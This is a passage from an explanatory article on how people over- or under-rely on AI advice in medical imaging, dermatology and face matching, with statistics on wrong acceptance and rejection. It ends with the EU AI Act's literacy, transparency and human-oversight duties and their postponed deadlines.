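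Experience helped a great deal, but when the suggestion was wrong, so were more than half of the very experienced readers' ratings. The run of correct suggestions at the start resembles the half-hour of good driving on Volvo's test track. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a smaller effect. Incorrect AI feedback cut accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the AI, tended to make users less sure of their diagnosis.

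Experts may instead reject advice too often. In *AI Knows Best?*, when the aid showed only its verdict, tutors wrongly rejected its advice at a rate of 20.6%, compared with 13.4% for lay people. The lean towards rejection was far stronger in a study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues (2025), *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. When a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the correct answer only 10% of the time. When the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85.6% of the time. In these cases, the advice corrected 139 diagnoses and made 82 correct ones wrong, which explains why overall accuracy rose so little.

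| Users and information | Wrong acceptance | Wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Plainest of four interfaces | 56.2% | 32.2% |
| Richest of four interfaces | 64.6% | 22.6% |
| Model's two most likely answers | 61.0% | 23.0% |
| Quiz teams | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| Dermatologists | 14.4% | 90.0% |

The rows come from different tasks, and the rates for quiz teams and dermatologists take into account whether people's first answers were right, so not all the rates can be compared by size. They do show that no single message suits everyone. A lesson that stresses an AI's mistakes might help someone who accepts most wrong advice, but it would probably make these dermatologists perform worse.

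How much people say they trust advice does not reliably show whether they will follow it, so researchers also need to observe what they do. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them from nursing, trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

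### Changing when people see the advice

Designers can also make users think about a case before they see any advice, which relies less on users' ability to spot errors. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Some saw the AI's advice at once, while others had to ask for it. People who did not ask did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. Those who did ask were more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong, presumably because they were already unsure. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

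*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested a more promising design, which divided a question into smaller parts that people answered without seeing the model's answers. People who instead saw the two likely answers benefited when the model was right but not when it was wrong, and people who answered the smaller parts did not show this pattern. Dividing the question keeps human judgement independent, but it requires more human work and suits only questions that someone can break up.

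### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses all three methods. It distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems, from deployers, who use them in their work. Articles 13 and 14 apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for selecting job applicants or assessing credit. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed many of the Act's deadlines.

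| Provision | Duty in the Act as adopted | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers take measures to give staff who use AI sufficient knowledge of it | Since February 2025; amended in July 2026 |
| Article 13, information for deployers | Providers supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and the known or foreseeable circumstances that affect them | December 2027 or August 2028 |
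| Article 14, human oversight | Providers design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The December date, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives as 2 December 2027, is for systems in the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The postponement did not weaken the human oversight duties for Annex III systems, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The Omnibus also changed the rules on AI literacy, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), but Lewis Silkin (2026) still advises organisations to document what they do about literacy, in proportion to their circumstances.

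Article 4 is the closest to training, but it does not require a test of whether people supervise AI better afterwards. The physician trial shows why that matters, since its participants had taken a longer course than most employees are likely to get. Article 13 resembles a car manual. It can require providers to disclose the errors they know about or could foresee, but Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that such a list will omit many of a language model's errors.

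Article 14 goes furthest, because it makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee. Awareness of automation bias is only one part of this duty. The physicians' course in critical evaluation did not prevent the harm from flawed advice. A case-by-case rating like Qazi and colleagues' traffic light could give overseers information they can act on. Article 26 also requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

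These duties may not apply to the situation in the physician trials. The Act classifies systems largely by intended purpose, so a general chatbot that a doctor consults on their own initiative may not count as high-risk, even if the doctor relies on it for a diagnosis.
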